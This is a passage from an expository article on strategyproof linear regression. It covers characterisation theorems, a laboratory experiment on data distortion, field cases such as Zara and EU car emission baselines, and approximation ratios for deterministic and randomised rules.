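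Impartial rules also fit poorly. Chen and colleagues note that none gives an unbiased estimate of a true line when the labels have random errors. To see why, let $a_j$ be the rate at which the average value of $g_j$ rises with supplier $j$'s expected label. If the true slope rises by 1, supplier $j$'s expected label rises by $x_j$, and an unbiased slope must also rise by 1, so $\sum_j a_j x_j = 1$. If the true intercept rises by 1, every expected label rises by 1 and the fitted intercept changes by $-\sum_j a_j x_j$. An unbiased intercept must also rise by 1, so $\sum_j a_j x_j = -1$, which is a contradiction.

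### What all strategyproof rules have in common

LAD, resistant lines and impartial rules look quite different, but from the point of view of a single supplier they all work in the same way. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when, for every supplier $i$ and every set of reports from the others, there are two bounds $\ell_i \le h_i$ such that

$$\hat{y}_i = \operatorname{med}(\tilde{y}_i,\ \ell_i,\ h_i) .$$

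The prediction equals the supplier's report if the report is between the bounds, and otherwise equals the nearer bound. The bounds may be infinite and may depend on the features and the other reports, but not on $\tilde{y}_i$.

For the person at income 16, the bounds under LAD are 13.4 and 20.4. Under an impartial rule, the two bounds are equal. If a group in a resistant line has only one member, that person's bounds are infinite, so their prediction always matches their report. OLS is not strategyproof because the prediction for the person at income 16 rises by 5/12 of a unit for each unit increase in their report. Under a strategyproof rule, it would have to rise by a full unit or not at all.

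A rule of this form is strategyproof because an honest report gives the supplier the prediction between the bounds that is closest to the true label. For the converse, hold the other reports fixed and consider all the predictions that the supplier could get. Suppose they include 0 and 10 but nothing in between, and the true label is 4. A supplier who worries about running out may prefer 10, while one who worries about surplus stock prefers 0. Both would get the same prediction if they reported the label honestly, so one of them will lie. The possible predictions therefore can't have gaps, and an honest report must produce the one nearest the true label.

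This argument depends on the assumption that suppliers can dislike errors in one direction more than in the other. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, show that when fitting a constant, more rules are strategyproof if everyone dislikes errors in both directions equally, and that some of these rules jump from one value to another. For example, a rule could ask one manager for a number and return 0 or 10, whichever is closer. A manager who could sell 4 jackets and dislikes both errors equally would report 4. Huang and colleagues assume symmetric losses, so their definition of strategyproofness admits some rules that Chen and colleagues' doesn't.

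### Why there is still no complete list

An analyst can use the theorem to test whether a rule is strategyproof, but not to write down all the strategyproof rules, because everyone's predictions have to lie on the same line. If the analyst chooses bounds for two suppliers, their predictions determine the line and therefore everyone else's predictions, which must also have the form the theorem requires.

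Suppose three suppliers are at $x = 1$, 2 and 3. The first supplier's prediction is always their own report, and the third's is the median of all three reports. Both predictions have the required form, but on a straight line the second supplier's prediction has to be the average of the other two. If the true labels are 0, 4 and 10 and everyone reports truthfully, the third supplier's prediction is 4 and the second's is 2. By reporting 8 instead, the second supplier can raise the third's prediction to 8 and their own to 4, which is their true label.

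Moulin didn't face this problem, because fitting a constant gives everyone the same prediction. Each supplier's conditions then apply to the same number, and solving them gives the generalised medians. Chen and colleagues tried to do the same for regression but succeeded only for impartial rules with one feature.

They suggest that phantoms, which are artificial data points with fixed features and labels, may be part of the answer. An analyst can add phantoms to any of the families they propose without giving anyone a reason to lie. It isn't known whether adding phantoms would generate every strategyproof rule, or how many would be enough. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues still listed a complete characterisation as an open problem.

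## Do real people distort their data, and does a strategyproof rule stop them?

In laboratory experiments, people distort their data a good deal when OLS fits the line and about half as much under a strategyproof rule. They don't stop altogether, even though lying can no longer help them. Evidence from outside the laboratory is much scarcer.

### Ninety-six students and a tax line

Perote and colleagues tested 96 undergraduates at the University of Valencia in groups of eight. Six groups played under OLS and six under the resistant line, a strategyproof rule that fits a line with medians. Each group played 48 rounds of a game about income tax. In every round, the eight members had incomes of 2, 4, 6, up to 16, and each privately learned their "contribution", which was their income plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The true line relating contribution to income therefore had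 a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

Everyone then reported a contribution between 0 and 24, and the software fitted a line to the reports. Participants earned 5 units minus the line's distance from their true contribution, with a minimum of 0. Incomes rotated, so each person had each income six times. Both treatments used the same random errors, so the errors can't explain the difference between them. After each round, participants saw the fitted line and their own result, but not the others' contributions or reports.

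| Average over all rounds | OLS | Resistant line | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Fitted slope | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Fitted intercept | 1.45 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 | – |

If everyone had been honest, OLS would have done best, with predictions off by about 1.4 on average and earnings of about 3.6 per round. Lying reduced the OLS groups' earnings by roughly 0.7 per round, and the groups with the resistant line earned more than the OLS groups by about half that amount.

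### What six groups can show

The experiment produced thousands of reports, but members of a group react to the same fitted lines, so their reports aren't independent. Perote and colleagues therefore averaged each group's reports over all its rounds, which left six averages per treatment. They compared the treatments with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all twelve groups and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two sets of six at least as much as observed.

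The p-value for distortion is 0.0039, which is what the test's usual approximation gives when each of the six OLS groups distorted more than all six resistant-line groups. (The paper calls this value one-sided, but it is two-sided.) The p-value is 0.0104 for both slope and earnings, which corresponds to the expected result in 34 of the 36 pairings of an OLS group with a resistant-line group.

The evidence on bias is weaker. Perote and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the six estimates in a treatment centre on the true value. The p-value of 0.028 for the OLS slope means that all six groups had a slope below 1. For the OLS intercept they report a p-value of 0.046, which is an approximation. The exact value for six groups is 0.0625, above the usual 5% threshold.

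They call the resistant line "empirically unbiased" because neither its slope nor its intercept differs significantly from the true value. But an exact test on six groups can't reach significance at the 5% level unless all six err in the same direction, so it could easily miss a small bias. A slope of 0.96 is still much closer to the true value than 0.80.

### Who lied most?

Under OLS, distortion rose with income. Under the resistant line it hardly varied.

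| Income | Distortion, OLS | Best lie under OLS if the others are honest | Distortion, resistant line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.5 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.9 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 5.0 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 2.80 | 6.5 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2.53 | 6.7 | 1.26 |
| 12 | 2.93 | 5.7 | 1.46 |
| 14 | 3.48 | 3.9 | 1.21 |
| 16 | 4.23 | 2.1 | 1.48 |

The "best lie" column is calculated, not taken from the study. It applies the formula for the best false report to someone who expects everyone else to report honestly, and averages the size of the lie over the random errors. People with middle incomes have the least leverage, so they need to lie the most. But participants in the middle lied by less than half the calculated amount, while those at 16 lied by about twice the calculated amount. The participants also stayed well short of the full equilibrium, in which at least six of the eight would report 0 or 24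 and the average distortion would exceed 4.

Perote and colleagues infer from the rising pattern that participants expected each other to lie. They argue that distortion wouldn't have depended on income if people had expected a slope close to 1. That can't be quite right, because leverage depends on income whatever the slope. But the flattened line does offer an explanation. On average it ran 1.7 below the true value at income 16, which gave people there an extra reason to overstate. At income 2 it ran 1.0 too high, but anyone who wanted to pull it down could report no less than 0. That limit probably also helped to flatten the line, because low earners had far more room to overstate than to understate.

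### Why lie when it can't help?

Perote and colleagues didn't expect perfect honesty under the resistant line. They thought many participants wouldn't realise that reporting the truth was their best option, and the instructions didn't say so.

Playing the game wouldn't have taught them either. Most lies don't move the line under this rule, so someone who exaggerates usually gets the same payoff as an honest person and sees no reason to stop. Distortion started at about 1.5 and stayed roughly there for all 48 rounds. (Under OLS it fell from about 3.5 to between 2.5 and 3.)

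It is less clear that people lied because lying did them no harm. The rule ignores the reports at incomes 8 and 10, and the instructions pointed this out. If participants had been considering whether a lie could hurt them, they should have distorted most at those two incomes. The average distortion was 1.34 there and 1.31 at the other incomes. That looks more like confusion or habit, although the data are not conclusive.

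The average distortion of 1.32 thus overstates the problem for the analyst, because many of these lies never reached the fitted line.

### What the experiment leaves out

The two treatments differed in their instructions as well as their rule. The OLS instructions worked through two false reports that raised earnings, both in the eight-person example. The resistant-line instructions showed one false report that made no difference and one that cut earnings from 3.7 to 2.1. All of these examples were accurate, but some of the gap between 2.79 and 1.32 may come from showing one set of students how to lie profitably. A supplier who had to discover this without help might lie less under OLS.

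The payoffs also built in the assumption that people want an accurate prediction, so the experiment tests what people do if they have that preference, not whether real suppliers have it. The participants were students in groups of eight, and the data had a single feature. In a larger group, each person would typically have less influence and need a bigger lie. With several features, people would find it much harder to work out which way to lie.

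The earnings result is the least reliable of the three. The 2012 working paper gives average earnings of 3.26 under the resistant line, but its figures for the eight incomes average 3.38, and the two should match because every income came up equally often. At ten units to the euro, an earnings gap of 0.35 units per round over 48 rounds should also come to 1.68 euros, but the average payments were 17.03 and 17.36 euros, only 0.33 apart. The abstract of the version that Perote and colleagues published in 2015 still reports more misrepresentation and serious bias under OLS, but it makes a weaker claim about earnings. The working paper reported that participants earned significantly less under OLS, while the published abstract says only that they "never earn less" under the resistant line.

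### Did Zara's managers inflate their orders?

There is little field evidence. No published study seems to describe an organisation that switched to a strategyproof regression rule and checked whether its data suppliers became more honest. Even the standard example, Zara, is based mostly on inference.

Caro and Gallien inferred from the way Zara rewarded its managers that the managers inflated their requests. They supported this inference with a theoretical model of stock rationing, not with order data. Later work on strategic regression has sometimes cited them as if they had shown that the practice was widespread.

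Juan Correa, an MIT student who helped build the new system, spent two weeks shadowing a manager at a Zara store in Dallas. According to MIT News' *Research collaboration and math model guided intern through 'fast fashion' world*, Correa found that some stores received too much stock and others too little. The article attributes this to managers who often couldn't predict their sales and didn't know what other stores needed. Honest mistakes would therefore leave stores with unsold clothes, just as deliberate distortion would.

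Managers may also have had a reason not to exaggerate. The teaching case *Zara's operating model* (Lewis, 2017) lists sales growth and forecast precision among the critical measures of their performance, and managers sent in their sales forecasts through their orders. A manager who ordered 40 jackets and sold 20 would have looked bad on precision.

To separate exaggeration from error, someone would have to compare requests with later sales in stores that received everything they asked for, and check whether requests exceeded sales by more for articles that managers expected to run short. Even that would describe only the old process, and wouldn't show whether managers distorted the requests that went into the new forecasts.

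### Carmakers and the starting line for emissions cuts

The closest documented case comes from the European Union's limits on carbon dioxide from new cars. In the late 2010s the EU was replacing its laboratory test with a new one. Carmakers still had to meet their current target on the old test, but results on the new test would set the baseline for percentage cuts in 2025 and 2030. A carmaker therefore gained from low emissions on the old test and high emissions on the new one. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* called this a huge incentive that the European Commission had created unintentionally.

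In July 2018, the Commission publicly accused carmakers of inflating their emissions figures, which the manufacturers denied (Müller, 2018, *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*). The Commission's research centre had examined 114 sets of test data. According to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, declared emissions under the new test were on average 4.5% above measured emissions. Under the old test, declared figures were typically about 4% below. Random error is unlikely to explain this, since the gap changed direction when the carmakers' incentive did.

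The research centre also found some evidence that carmakers had set up their test cars to emit more. Transport & Environment, a campaign group that published the Commission's findings, mentions depleted batteries and altered gear-shift patterns.

A regression does enter the final rules. In its regulation on car emissions, the European Union (2025) bases each manufacturer's target for 2025 to 2029 on a line,

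$$\text{target} = \text{fleet-wide target} + a \times (\text{manufacturer's average car mass} - \text{reference mass}),$$

and derives the slope $a$ from an OLS fit to the mass and emissions of every new car registered in 2021. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, calculated a slope of −0.0144 grams per kilometre for each kilogram, and a fleet-wide target of 93.6 grams. A manufacturer whose cars are 100 kg heavier than the reference thus gets a target 1.4 grams lower.

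Carmakers had more to gain from raising the height of the line. A baseline 4.5% too high would have loosened everyone's target by about 4 grams. But the EU calculates the height from average measured emissions, not from the fitted line, so declaring more than the test showed doesn't raise it. Setting up the test car to emit more still could, unless the testing rules prevent it. The slope is also partly protected, because the EU divides it by the average emissions of nearly the same cars. If every carmaker inflated its figures by the same percentage, the effect would cancel out.

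This is good evidence that companies will distort data that determine their future targets, but it isn't a clean example of manipulated regression, because the 114 data sets predate the 2020 and 2021 figures that the EU used for the final line. Carmakers also wanted the line as high as possible, not close to their true emissions, so LAD wouldn't have made honesty their best choice, and checking the data was the better defence.

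### Diagnosis codes are a different case

The evidence is much stronger for people who alter the inputs to a finished model. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers according to a formula that predicts each patient's costs from their diagnoses. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers report more diagnoses, or more severe ones, to collect higher payments. It cites a projection that this would cost the government $40 billion in 2025.

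These insurers are responding to coefficients that already exist. Kaur and colleagues assume that the government can fit its model to honest data, for instance from before it introduced the formula. Medicare's experience therefore shows that organisations will falsify data when a formula determines their income, but not that they do so to change the formula. But if an agency later refits its model to the inflated diagnoses, the false entries will change the coefficients too, whether or not the insurers intended it.

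## How much accuracy does a strategyproof rule give up?

For a model with $d$ coefficients, the best strategyproof rule guarantees a squared error at most $d+1$ times the smallest possible. For a straight line, that is a factor of 3 in the worst case, but the loss can be much smaller. In the eight-person tax example, a strategyproof line is only 5% worse than OLS with honest reports.

The factor is an approximation ratio. For a rule $f$ and a given set of features, it is

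$$\max_{y}\ \frac{\sum_i (y_i - f_i(y))^2}{\min_\beta \sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2},$$

the rule's squared error on the true labels divided by that of the best-fitting model, for whichever labels make the fraction largest. The numerator assumes honest reports, since a strategyproof rule gives nobody a reason to lie. (The price of anarchy has the same denominator but lets suppliers lie.) If the labels lie exactly on a line, any rule with a finite ratio must return that line. And because the errors are squared, a ratio of 3 means that the typical error is about 1.7 times as large as it needs to be.

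### What was known in 2018

For fitting a single number, Feldman and Wilf (2011) had already proved in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* that the median has a ratio of 2, the lowest possible for a deterministic strategyproof rule. The ratio reaches 2 when, for example, half the stores could sell no jackets and the other half could sell 10. The mean is then off by 5 at every store, while the median is right for one half and off by 10 for the other, which doubles the squared error.

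For lines, Chen and colleagues could show only that the ratio of LAD is at most $n$, the number of suppliers. Let $\hat r$ be the residuals under LAD and $r^*$ those under OLS, both with honest reports. Then

$$\sum_i \hat r_i^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i |\hat r_i|\Big)^2 \le\; \Big(\sum_i |r_i^*|\Big)^2 \le\; n\sum_i (r_i^*)^2 .$$

The middle step holds because LAD has the smallest sum of absolute errors, and the last is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

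A guarantee that weakens as the data grow isn't very useful, and LAD can do this badly. Suppose eleven suppliers at $x = 1$ have a label of 1, eleven at $x = -1$ have a label of $-1$, and two more, at $x = 10$ and $x = -10$, have a label of 0. LAD fits the 22 middle suppliers exactly with $y = x$, but misses both outer labels by 10, for a squared error of 200. OLS returns a line with a slope of about 0.1 and a squared error of 19.8. LAD's error is about ten times as large, and with 1,001 suppliers in each middle group and the outer pair at $x = \pm 1{,}000$, it would be about a thousand times as large.

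Chen and colleagues proved that for some features no strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2. Their proof uses the two bounds, $\ell$ and $h$, between which a supplier's prediction equals their report. They chose features that give one supplier a leverage of exactly $1/2$, and they set everyone else's label to 0. If this supplier's label is $Y$, the smallest possible squared error is $Y^2/2$.

- If $h$ is positive, let $Y = h$. The line must then pass exactly through this supplier's point, and the best line that does so has a squared error of $h^2$, twice the minimum.
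- If $h$ is zero or negative, let $Y = 1$. The prediction is then at most 0, so this supplier alone contributes an error of at least 1, and the minimum is $1/2$.

Changing the leverage would strengthen one case and weaken the other, so this argument can't give a bound above 2. That left a wide gap between 2 and $n$, and Chen and colleagues asked whether any strategyproof rule does better than LAD.

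### Weighting by leverage

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues closed the gap with a small change to LAD. Their rule minimises

$$\sum_i \sqrt{H_{ii}}\;|\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\beta|,$$

where $H_{ii}$ is supplier $i$'s leverage, and breaks ties by choosing the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The weights depend only on the features, so the rule is group strategyproof, like any weighted LAD with a fixed tie-break.

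Of the 24 suppliers, the two outer ones each have a leverage of 0.49 and the others 0.046, so each outer report counts about three times as much as an inner one. This extra weight is enough to change the fit from $y = x$ to $y = 0$. The squared error falls from 200 to 22, 11% above the minimum.

The proof that the ratio never exceeds $d+1$ is short. Let $\hat r$ now stand for the residuals under the weighted rule.

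1. Split $\hat r$ into two perpendicular parts, $H\hat r$ and $\hat r - H\hat r$. Changing the coefficients can alter only the part $H\hat r$, so the other part is the same for every model. For OLS it is the whole residual, $r^*$. By Pythagoras,
$$\|\hat r\|^2 = \|r^*\|^2 + \|H\hat r\|^2 .$$

2. The vector $H\hat r$ is the sum of the columns of $H$, each multiplied by one residual. Column $i$ has length $\sqrt{H_{ii}}$, and a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so
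$$\|H\hat r\| \le \sum_i \sqrt{H_{ii}}\,|\hat r_i| .$$

3. The right-hand side is exactly what the rule minimises, so it can't be larger than the same sum for the OLS residuals, $\sum_i \sqrt{H_{ii}}\,|r_i^*|$.

4. By Cauchy–Schwarz, and because the leverages add up to $d$,
$$\sum_i \sqrt{H_{ii}}\,|r_i^*| \le \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i H_{ii}}\;\|r^*\| = \sqrt d\,\|r^*\| .$$

So $\|H\hat r\|^2$ is at most $d\,\|r^*\|^2$, and the total is at most $(d+1)\|r^*\|^2$.

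The weights help in step 4, where equal weights of 1 would make the sum under the square root $n$ instead of $d$. Huang and colleagues report that they proposed the weights and that ChatGPT derived the guarantee.

The result also holds if the analyst restricts the coefficients to a closed convex set, for instance by ruling out negative slopes. The comparison is then with the best model in that set, and $d$ becomes the number of directions in which the coefficients can still vary. An analyst who fixes the slope in advance and fits only the intercept gets a ratio of 2.

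In the eight-person example, where the weights leave the LAD line unchanged, $\|H\hat r\|^2$ is only about 4.2, while the proof would allow 182.

### Why no strategyproof rule can promise less

Huang and colleagues also prove that $d+1$ can't be improved. For a straight line, their construction needs six suppliers, one at $x=-1$, one at $x=1$ and four at $x=0$. Suppose the four in the middle have label 3 and the two at the ends have label 0. Every line then passes below 3 in the middle, above 0 at one of the ends, or both.

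Three quantities measure how badly a line fits: twice the amount by which it is too low in the middle, the amount by which it is too high at the left end, and the amount by which it is too high at the right end. For every line, these quantities add up to the same total $\tau$, which is 6 here, and their squares add up to the squared error. OLS returns a flat line at 2, which makes all three quantities equal to 2 and gives a squared error of $\tau^2/3 = 12$.

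A strategyproof rule can't generally divide the error this way. If $\tau$ were 0, all the labels would lie on one line, and a rule with a finite ratio would fit them exactly. If one supplier's label then moves away from that line, the two bounds make the prediction follow the label at first and then stop. Huang and colleagues show that the four in the middle can count as one supplier. The moving supplier's share of the error is zero until the prediction stops, and then it grows as fast as $\tau$ does.

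So for any given set of labels, a supplier's share either stays at zero or grows at the full rate when their own label moves. The sum of these rates is the number of suppliers with a positive share. But the total of the shares can grow only as fast as $\tau$. Over a wide enough range of labels, the average effect is the same whichever label moves, so the rates must add up to 1 on average. Nearly always, then, a single share equals $\tau$, the squared error is $\tau^2$, and the ratio is 3.

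With the labels in the example, leverage-weighted LAD reaches this limit. Many lines tie, and the tie-break picks $y=0$, which fits both ends exactly but is 3 too low for the four suppliers in the middle, giving a squared error of 36. Ordinary LAD with the same tie-break returns $y=3$, which has a squared error of 18, so the weights improve the guarantee but don't improve the fit on every dataset.

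The same argument works for $d$ coefficients, with $d+1$ shares instead of three. OLS divides the error equally among the shares, while a strategyproof rule usually leaves it all in one, so the ratio is $d+1$.

### Rules that draw lots

An analyst can also use a randomized rule. The safest way is to draw one of several strategyproof rules at random, without looking at the reports. No supplier can gain by lying, whichever rule is drawn, so suppliers needn't consider the odds. Such rules are called universally strategyproof, and Huang and colleagues show that they can't do better than $d+1$ either.

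One such rule picks two suppliers and draws the line through their reports. Dereziński and Warmuth (2017), in *Unbiased estimates for linear regression via volume sampling*, studied it for a different purpose, fitting a regression when labels are expensive to collect. For a line, they choose each pair with probability proportional to the squared distance between the two feature values, because points that are far apart determine a slope better. The expected squared error is exactly 3 times the minimum if no two suppliers share a feature value. In general, it is exactly $d+1$ times the minimum when $d$ suppliers determine a model with $d$ coefficients.

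Randomisation helps only if the analyst accepts a weaker guarantee. A rule is strategyproof in expectation if no false report lowers a supplier's expected loss, although a lie may lower the actual loss under some draws. Feldman and Wilf found the best rule of this kind for estimating a single number, assuming that a supplier's loss is the distance between the prediction and the truth. Their rule returns the mean with probability $1/2$ and otherwise returns one report, chosen at random.

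Suppose again that three stores could sell 10, 12 and 20 jackets. If the third manager adds 6 to their report, the mean rises by 2 towards 20. The rule uses the mean half the time, so this reduces the manager's expected error by 1 jacket. But with probability $1/6$ the rule returns the manager's own report, which is now 6 too high, and this increases the expected error by 1 jacket. The two effects cancel, so the manager gains nothing by lying. The rule's expected squared error is 1.5 times the minimum on every dataset, and Feldman and Wilf prove that no rule that is strategyproof in expectation has a lower ratio.

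Huang and colleagues extend this to regression by fitting some of the reports exactly and using least squares for the rest. For a straight line, the rule picks one supplier, with probability equal to half their leverage, and returns the line through that supplier's report with the smallest squared error.

In the tax example, the person with income 16 has a leverage of $5/12$, so the rule picks them with probability $5/24$. When it does, their prediction equals their report, so a lie makes the prediction wrong by the size of the lie. When the rule picks somebody else, a lie can still tilt the line in their favour. Averaged over all draws, this influence is also $5/24$ per unit of the lie, so the expected gain never exceeds the expected loss.

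The accuracy follows from a formula given earlier. Forcing the OLS line through supplier $i$'s true label raises the total squared error by $r_i^2/H_{ii}$, just as if supplier $i$ had told the lie that gives them a perfect prediction. Weighting this by the probability of picking each supplier gives

$$\sum_i \frac{H_{ii}}{2}\cdot\frac{r_i^2}{H_{ii}} = \frac12\sum_i r_i^2 .$$

The leverages cancel, so the expected error is exactly 1.5 times the minimum, whatever the data.

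With more coefficients, the rule has to fix more points. It draws a set $B$ of $b$ suppliers with probability

$$\frac{\det(H_B)}{\binom{d}{b}},$$

where $H_B$ contains the rows and columns of $H$ that belong to those suppliers. The probability of picking supplier $i$ is $\frac{b}{d}H_{ii}$, and their average remaining influence is $\frac{d-b}{d}H_{ii}$. Honesty is therefore safe if $b$ is at least half of $d$. The approximation ratio is at most $(d+1)/(d-b+1)$, which grows with $b$, so the best choice is exactly half. If $d$ is odd, the rule tosses a coin between the two nearest whole numbers. The result is

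$$2 - \frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil + 1},$$

where $\lceil d/2\rceil$ is half of $d$, rounded up. Huang and colleagues prove that this is the best possible ratio when suppliers' losses are absolute errors.

| Coefficients ($d$) | Best ratio, strategyproof | Best ratio, strategyproof in expectation (absolute loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 21 | 1.91 |

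The example with six suppliers shows why the ratio for a line can't go below 1.5. Fixing one point splits $\tau$ into two shares of $\tau/2$, for a squared error of $\tau^2/2$, while OLS splits it into three equal shares, for a squared error of $\tau^2/3$. To do better, a rule would have to spread the error over more than two shares on average.

Incentives prevent this. Suppose a supplier's prediction falls short of their label with probability $q$. If the label were slightly lower, the supplier could still report the higher value and face the same lottery. The prediction would then be slightly closer to the truth with probability $q$ and slightly further away with probability $1-q$. To remove any gain from misreporting, the supplier's honest loss must fall at a rate of at least $2q-1$ as the label falls. If $N$ is the average number of positive shares, these minimum rates add up to $2N-3$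 across the three suppliers. But the total loss grows at a rate of only 1 in $\tau$, so $N$ can't exceed 2. Letting some errors go in the opposite direction doesn't help, because they also increase the squared error.

### Why squared loss is the exception

These lotteries depend on exactly how suppliers feel about errors. A manager who minds the squared error would much rather avoid one large miss than several small ones. In the three-store example, such a manager does best by reporting 24.5 instead of 20. The lie raises the mean from 14 to 15.5, which is worth the risk of a forecast that is 4.5 too high. A rule that is strategyproof without a lottery doesn't have this problem, because no supplier with single-peaked preferences can gain by lying.

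A different lottery designed for suppliers with squared losses would not help, because Huang and colleagues prove that the best ratio for such suppliers is still $d+1$.

This is because a supplier's incentives under squared loss depend only on the average prediction. If honest reporting is a supplier's best choice and their true label rises slightly, their expected squared loss rises at a rate of twice the average shortfall, which is the label minus the average prediction. In the example with six suppliers, the average shares must still add up to $\tau$, as they do for any single line. The total loss is therefore zero when $\tau$ is zero and, averaged over many sets of labels, grows at a rate of $2\tau$. The averaged total is then $\tau^2$, three times the minimum, whichever lottery is used. Under absolute loss, the rate depends on how often a prediction falls short rather than by how much,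 so the analyst can lower the squared error by replacing large misses with small ones.

For every other power of the error, randomisation helps. Huang and colleagues draw two independent sets of $d$ suppliers and fit a model exactly to each set. For a straight line, each fit has an expected error of 3 times the minimum. Averaging the two lines lowers this to 2 times the minimum, because their independent errors partly cancel. But a supplier whose report determines just one of the two lines would exaggerate to pull the average towards their true value.

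To discourage this when the power $p$ in the supplier's loss is 1 or more, the rule sometimes returns a line that overshoots, giving one of the two lines a weight of about 1.21 and the other a weight of about $-0.21$, so that exaggeration backfires. How often the rule must overshoot depends on $p$. For $p=3$ the probability is 0.41, and the ratio for a line is 2.83. For squared loss the probability is 0.5, which cancels the gain from averaging and brings the ratio back to 3. The gain is tiny when $p$ is close to 2. Except for absolute loss, nobody knows whether better lotteries exist.

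All these randomised rules also require unrestricted coefficients. It is an open question whether they can be adapted to constraints, such as a ban on negative slopes.

### How much accuracy do ordinary data cost?

Ranking rules by their worst case can be a poor guide to their accuracy on a particular dataset. These are the squared errors on the true labels for the eight people in the tax example.

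| Rule | Squared error | Relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, everyone honest | 91.1 | 1 |
| LAD, with or without leverage weights | 95.4 | 1.05 |
| OLS, all eight strategic, reports from 0 to 24 | 104.5 | 1.15 |
| OLS, one person reports 2.3 instead of 10 | 115.8 | 1.27 |
| One random report fitted exactly, then OLS (expected) | 136.7 | 1.5 |
| Line through two random reports (expected) | 273.4 | 3 |

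The rule with the best worst-case ratio, 1.5, is less accurate here than OLS is when one agent lies. Leverage-weighted LAD has a worst-case ratio of 3 but loses only 5% in accuracy.

The accuracy gap between LAD and the rule that fits one random report exactly grows with more data. Suppose the true labels are a straight line plus independent, normally distributed errors with variance $\sigma^2$. The smallest possible squared error is then about $n\sigma^2$. LAD adds about $0.57\,d\sigma^2$ to this by the standard large-sample formula, regardless of $n$. With 100 suppliers and a straight line, LAD's error is about 1% above the minimum. The other rule's error is still 50% above the minimum, because it forces the line through a single noisy point no matter how many others there are.

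Dereziński and Warmuth can bring their ratio as close to 1 as they like by averaging repeated draws, since each draw returns the OLS coefficients on average. This doesn't help when data suppliers are strategic, because the average approaches OLS as the number of draws grows, which restores the incentive to lie.

The approximation ratio also measures error only on the suppliers' own points. An analyst usually cares about new cases or the coefficients themselves, so what matters is how far the fitted model is from the true one. For estimating a single number, statisticians have known for a century that the median of a large normal sample has a mean squared error about $\pi/2$, or 1.57, times that of the mean, as Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) recount in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*. *Robustness in sparse linear models* (2015) reports that in regression with few coefficients and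 normal errors, the variance of OLS is about $2/\pi$ of the variance of LAD. An analyst who switches from OLS to LAD in that setting therefore needs about 57% more data to estimate the coefficients equally well.

This matters less for predictions. With 100 suppliers, a straight line and new cases that resemble the old ones, the mean squared error of a prediction is about $1.02\sigma^2$ under OLS and $1.03\sigma^2$ under LAD, since most of it is noise that no line could predict. LAD can be more accurate than OLS if large errors are more common than under the normal distribution, as with double-exponential errors, which have a sharp peak and long tails.

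Leverage weights give up a little more accuracy. If everyone's errors have the same distribution, equal weights are the most efficient choice for LAD. In a large dataset with incomes spread as in the tax example, leverage weights raise the variance of the slope by about 2% and the variance of the line's height at the average income by about 5%. This seems a small loss for a guarantee that doesn't weaken as $n$ grows.

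Skewed data are a more serious problem, because the median and the mean then differ however large the sample is. When the goal is to estimate a single number and all the values lie between 0 and 1, the median can be 0 while the mean is close to 0.5, as in the earlier example of 51 zeros and 49 ones. The median's squared error in large samples can therefore reach $1/4$. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that some strategyproof rules reduce this worst case to $1/16$, an error of at most 0.25, and that no strategyproof rule can do better.

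One of these rules is the median with evenly spaced phantoms that Hossain and Shah obtained from the equilibrium of averaging. Its approximation ratio is therefore the price of anarchy of averaging, which is at least $n$, although the errors in that worst case are tiny. The rule is far worse than the median by approximation ratio, even though it is as good as a strategyproof rule can be by the other measure. An analyst who knows roughly how large the errors are should probably care more about their size than about the ratio.

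Caragiannis and colleagues also compared the two rules on normal distributions cut off at 0 and 1. The rule with evenly spaced phantoms had lower error than the median for most combinations of mean and spread, and it did best when the values were widely spread.

Even for symmetric distributions, the median isn't quite the best choice. If the number of suppliers is even, the analyst can add a single phantom at a finite value. The rule then returns the phantom if it lies between the two middle reports, and otherwise the nearer of the two. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this never increases the mean squared error, wherever the phantom is placed, and usually reduces it. The improvement shrinks as the sample grows, because the two middle reports move closer together.

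No comparable theory exists for lines. In 2018, Chen and colleagues suggested studying the accuracy of strategyproof regression on data drawn from a probability distribution. Huang and colleagues analyse only the worst case. The large-sample formulas for LAD cover part of the question, but not whether another strategyproof rule would estimate a line more precisely.

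## What changes when one supplier controls many data points?

LAD stops being strategyproof when a supplier holds several data points and cares about the average error across them. The supplier can gain by misreporting values so that the prediction gets worse at one point but better at others. If the analyst fits only one coefficient, a modified version of LAD is strategyproof but loses some accuracy. The modification fails for a line with an intercept, and there may be no good replacement.

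Suppose three regional managers each report for three stores, and the company makes one jacket forecast for all nine.

| Manager | What the stores could sell | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 20 | 20 |
| B | 8, 9, 12 | 9 |
| C | 11, 18, 19 | 18 |

With honest reports, LAD returns the median of the nine labels, which is 12. Its predictions for manager A's stores are off by 2, 8 and 8, or 6 on average. If A reports 20 for the store that could sell 10, the median rises to 18. The errors become 8, 2 and 2, and their average falls to 4.

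This is consistent with the earlier proof that LAD is group strategyproof. If we treat A's three stores as a coalition, one member loses, as the proof requires, because the first store's error rises from 2 to 8. A single manager who adds up the stores' errors will accept that increase, although three separate managers wouldn't all agree to it.

### Project-and-fit

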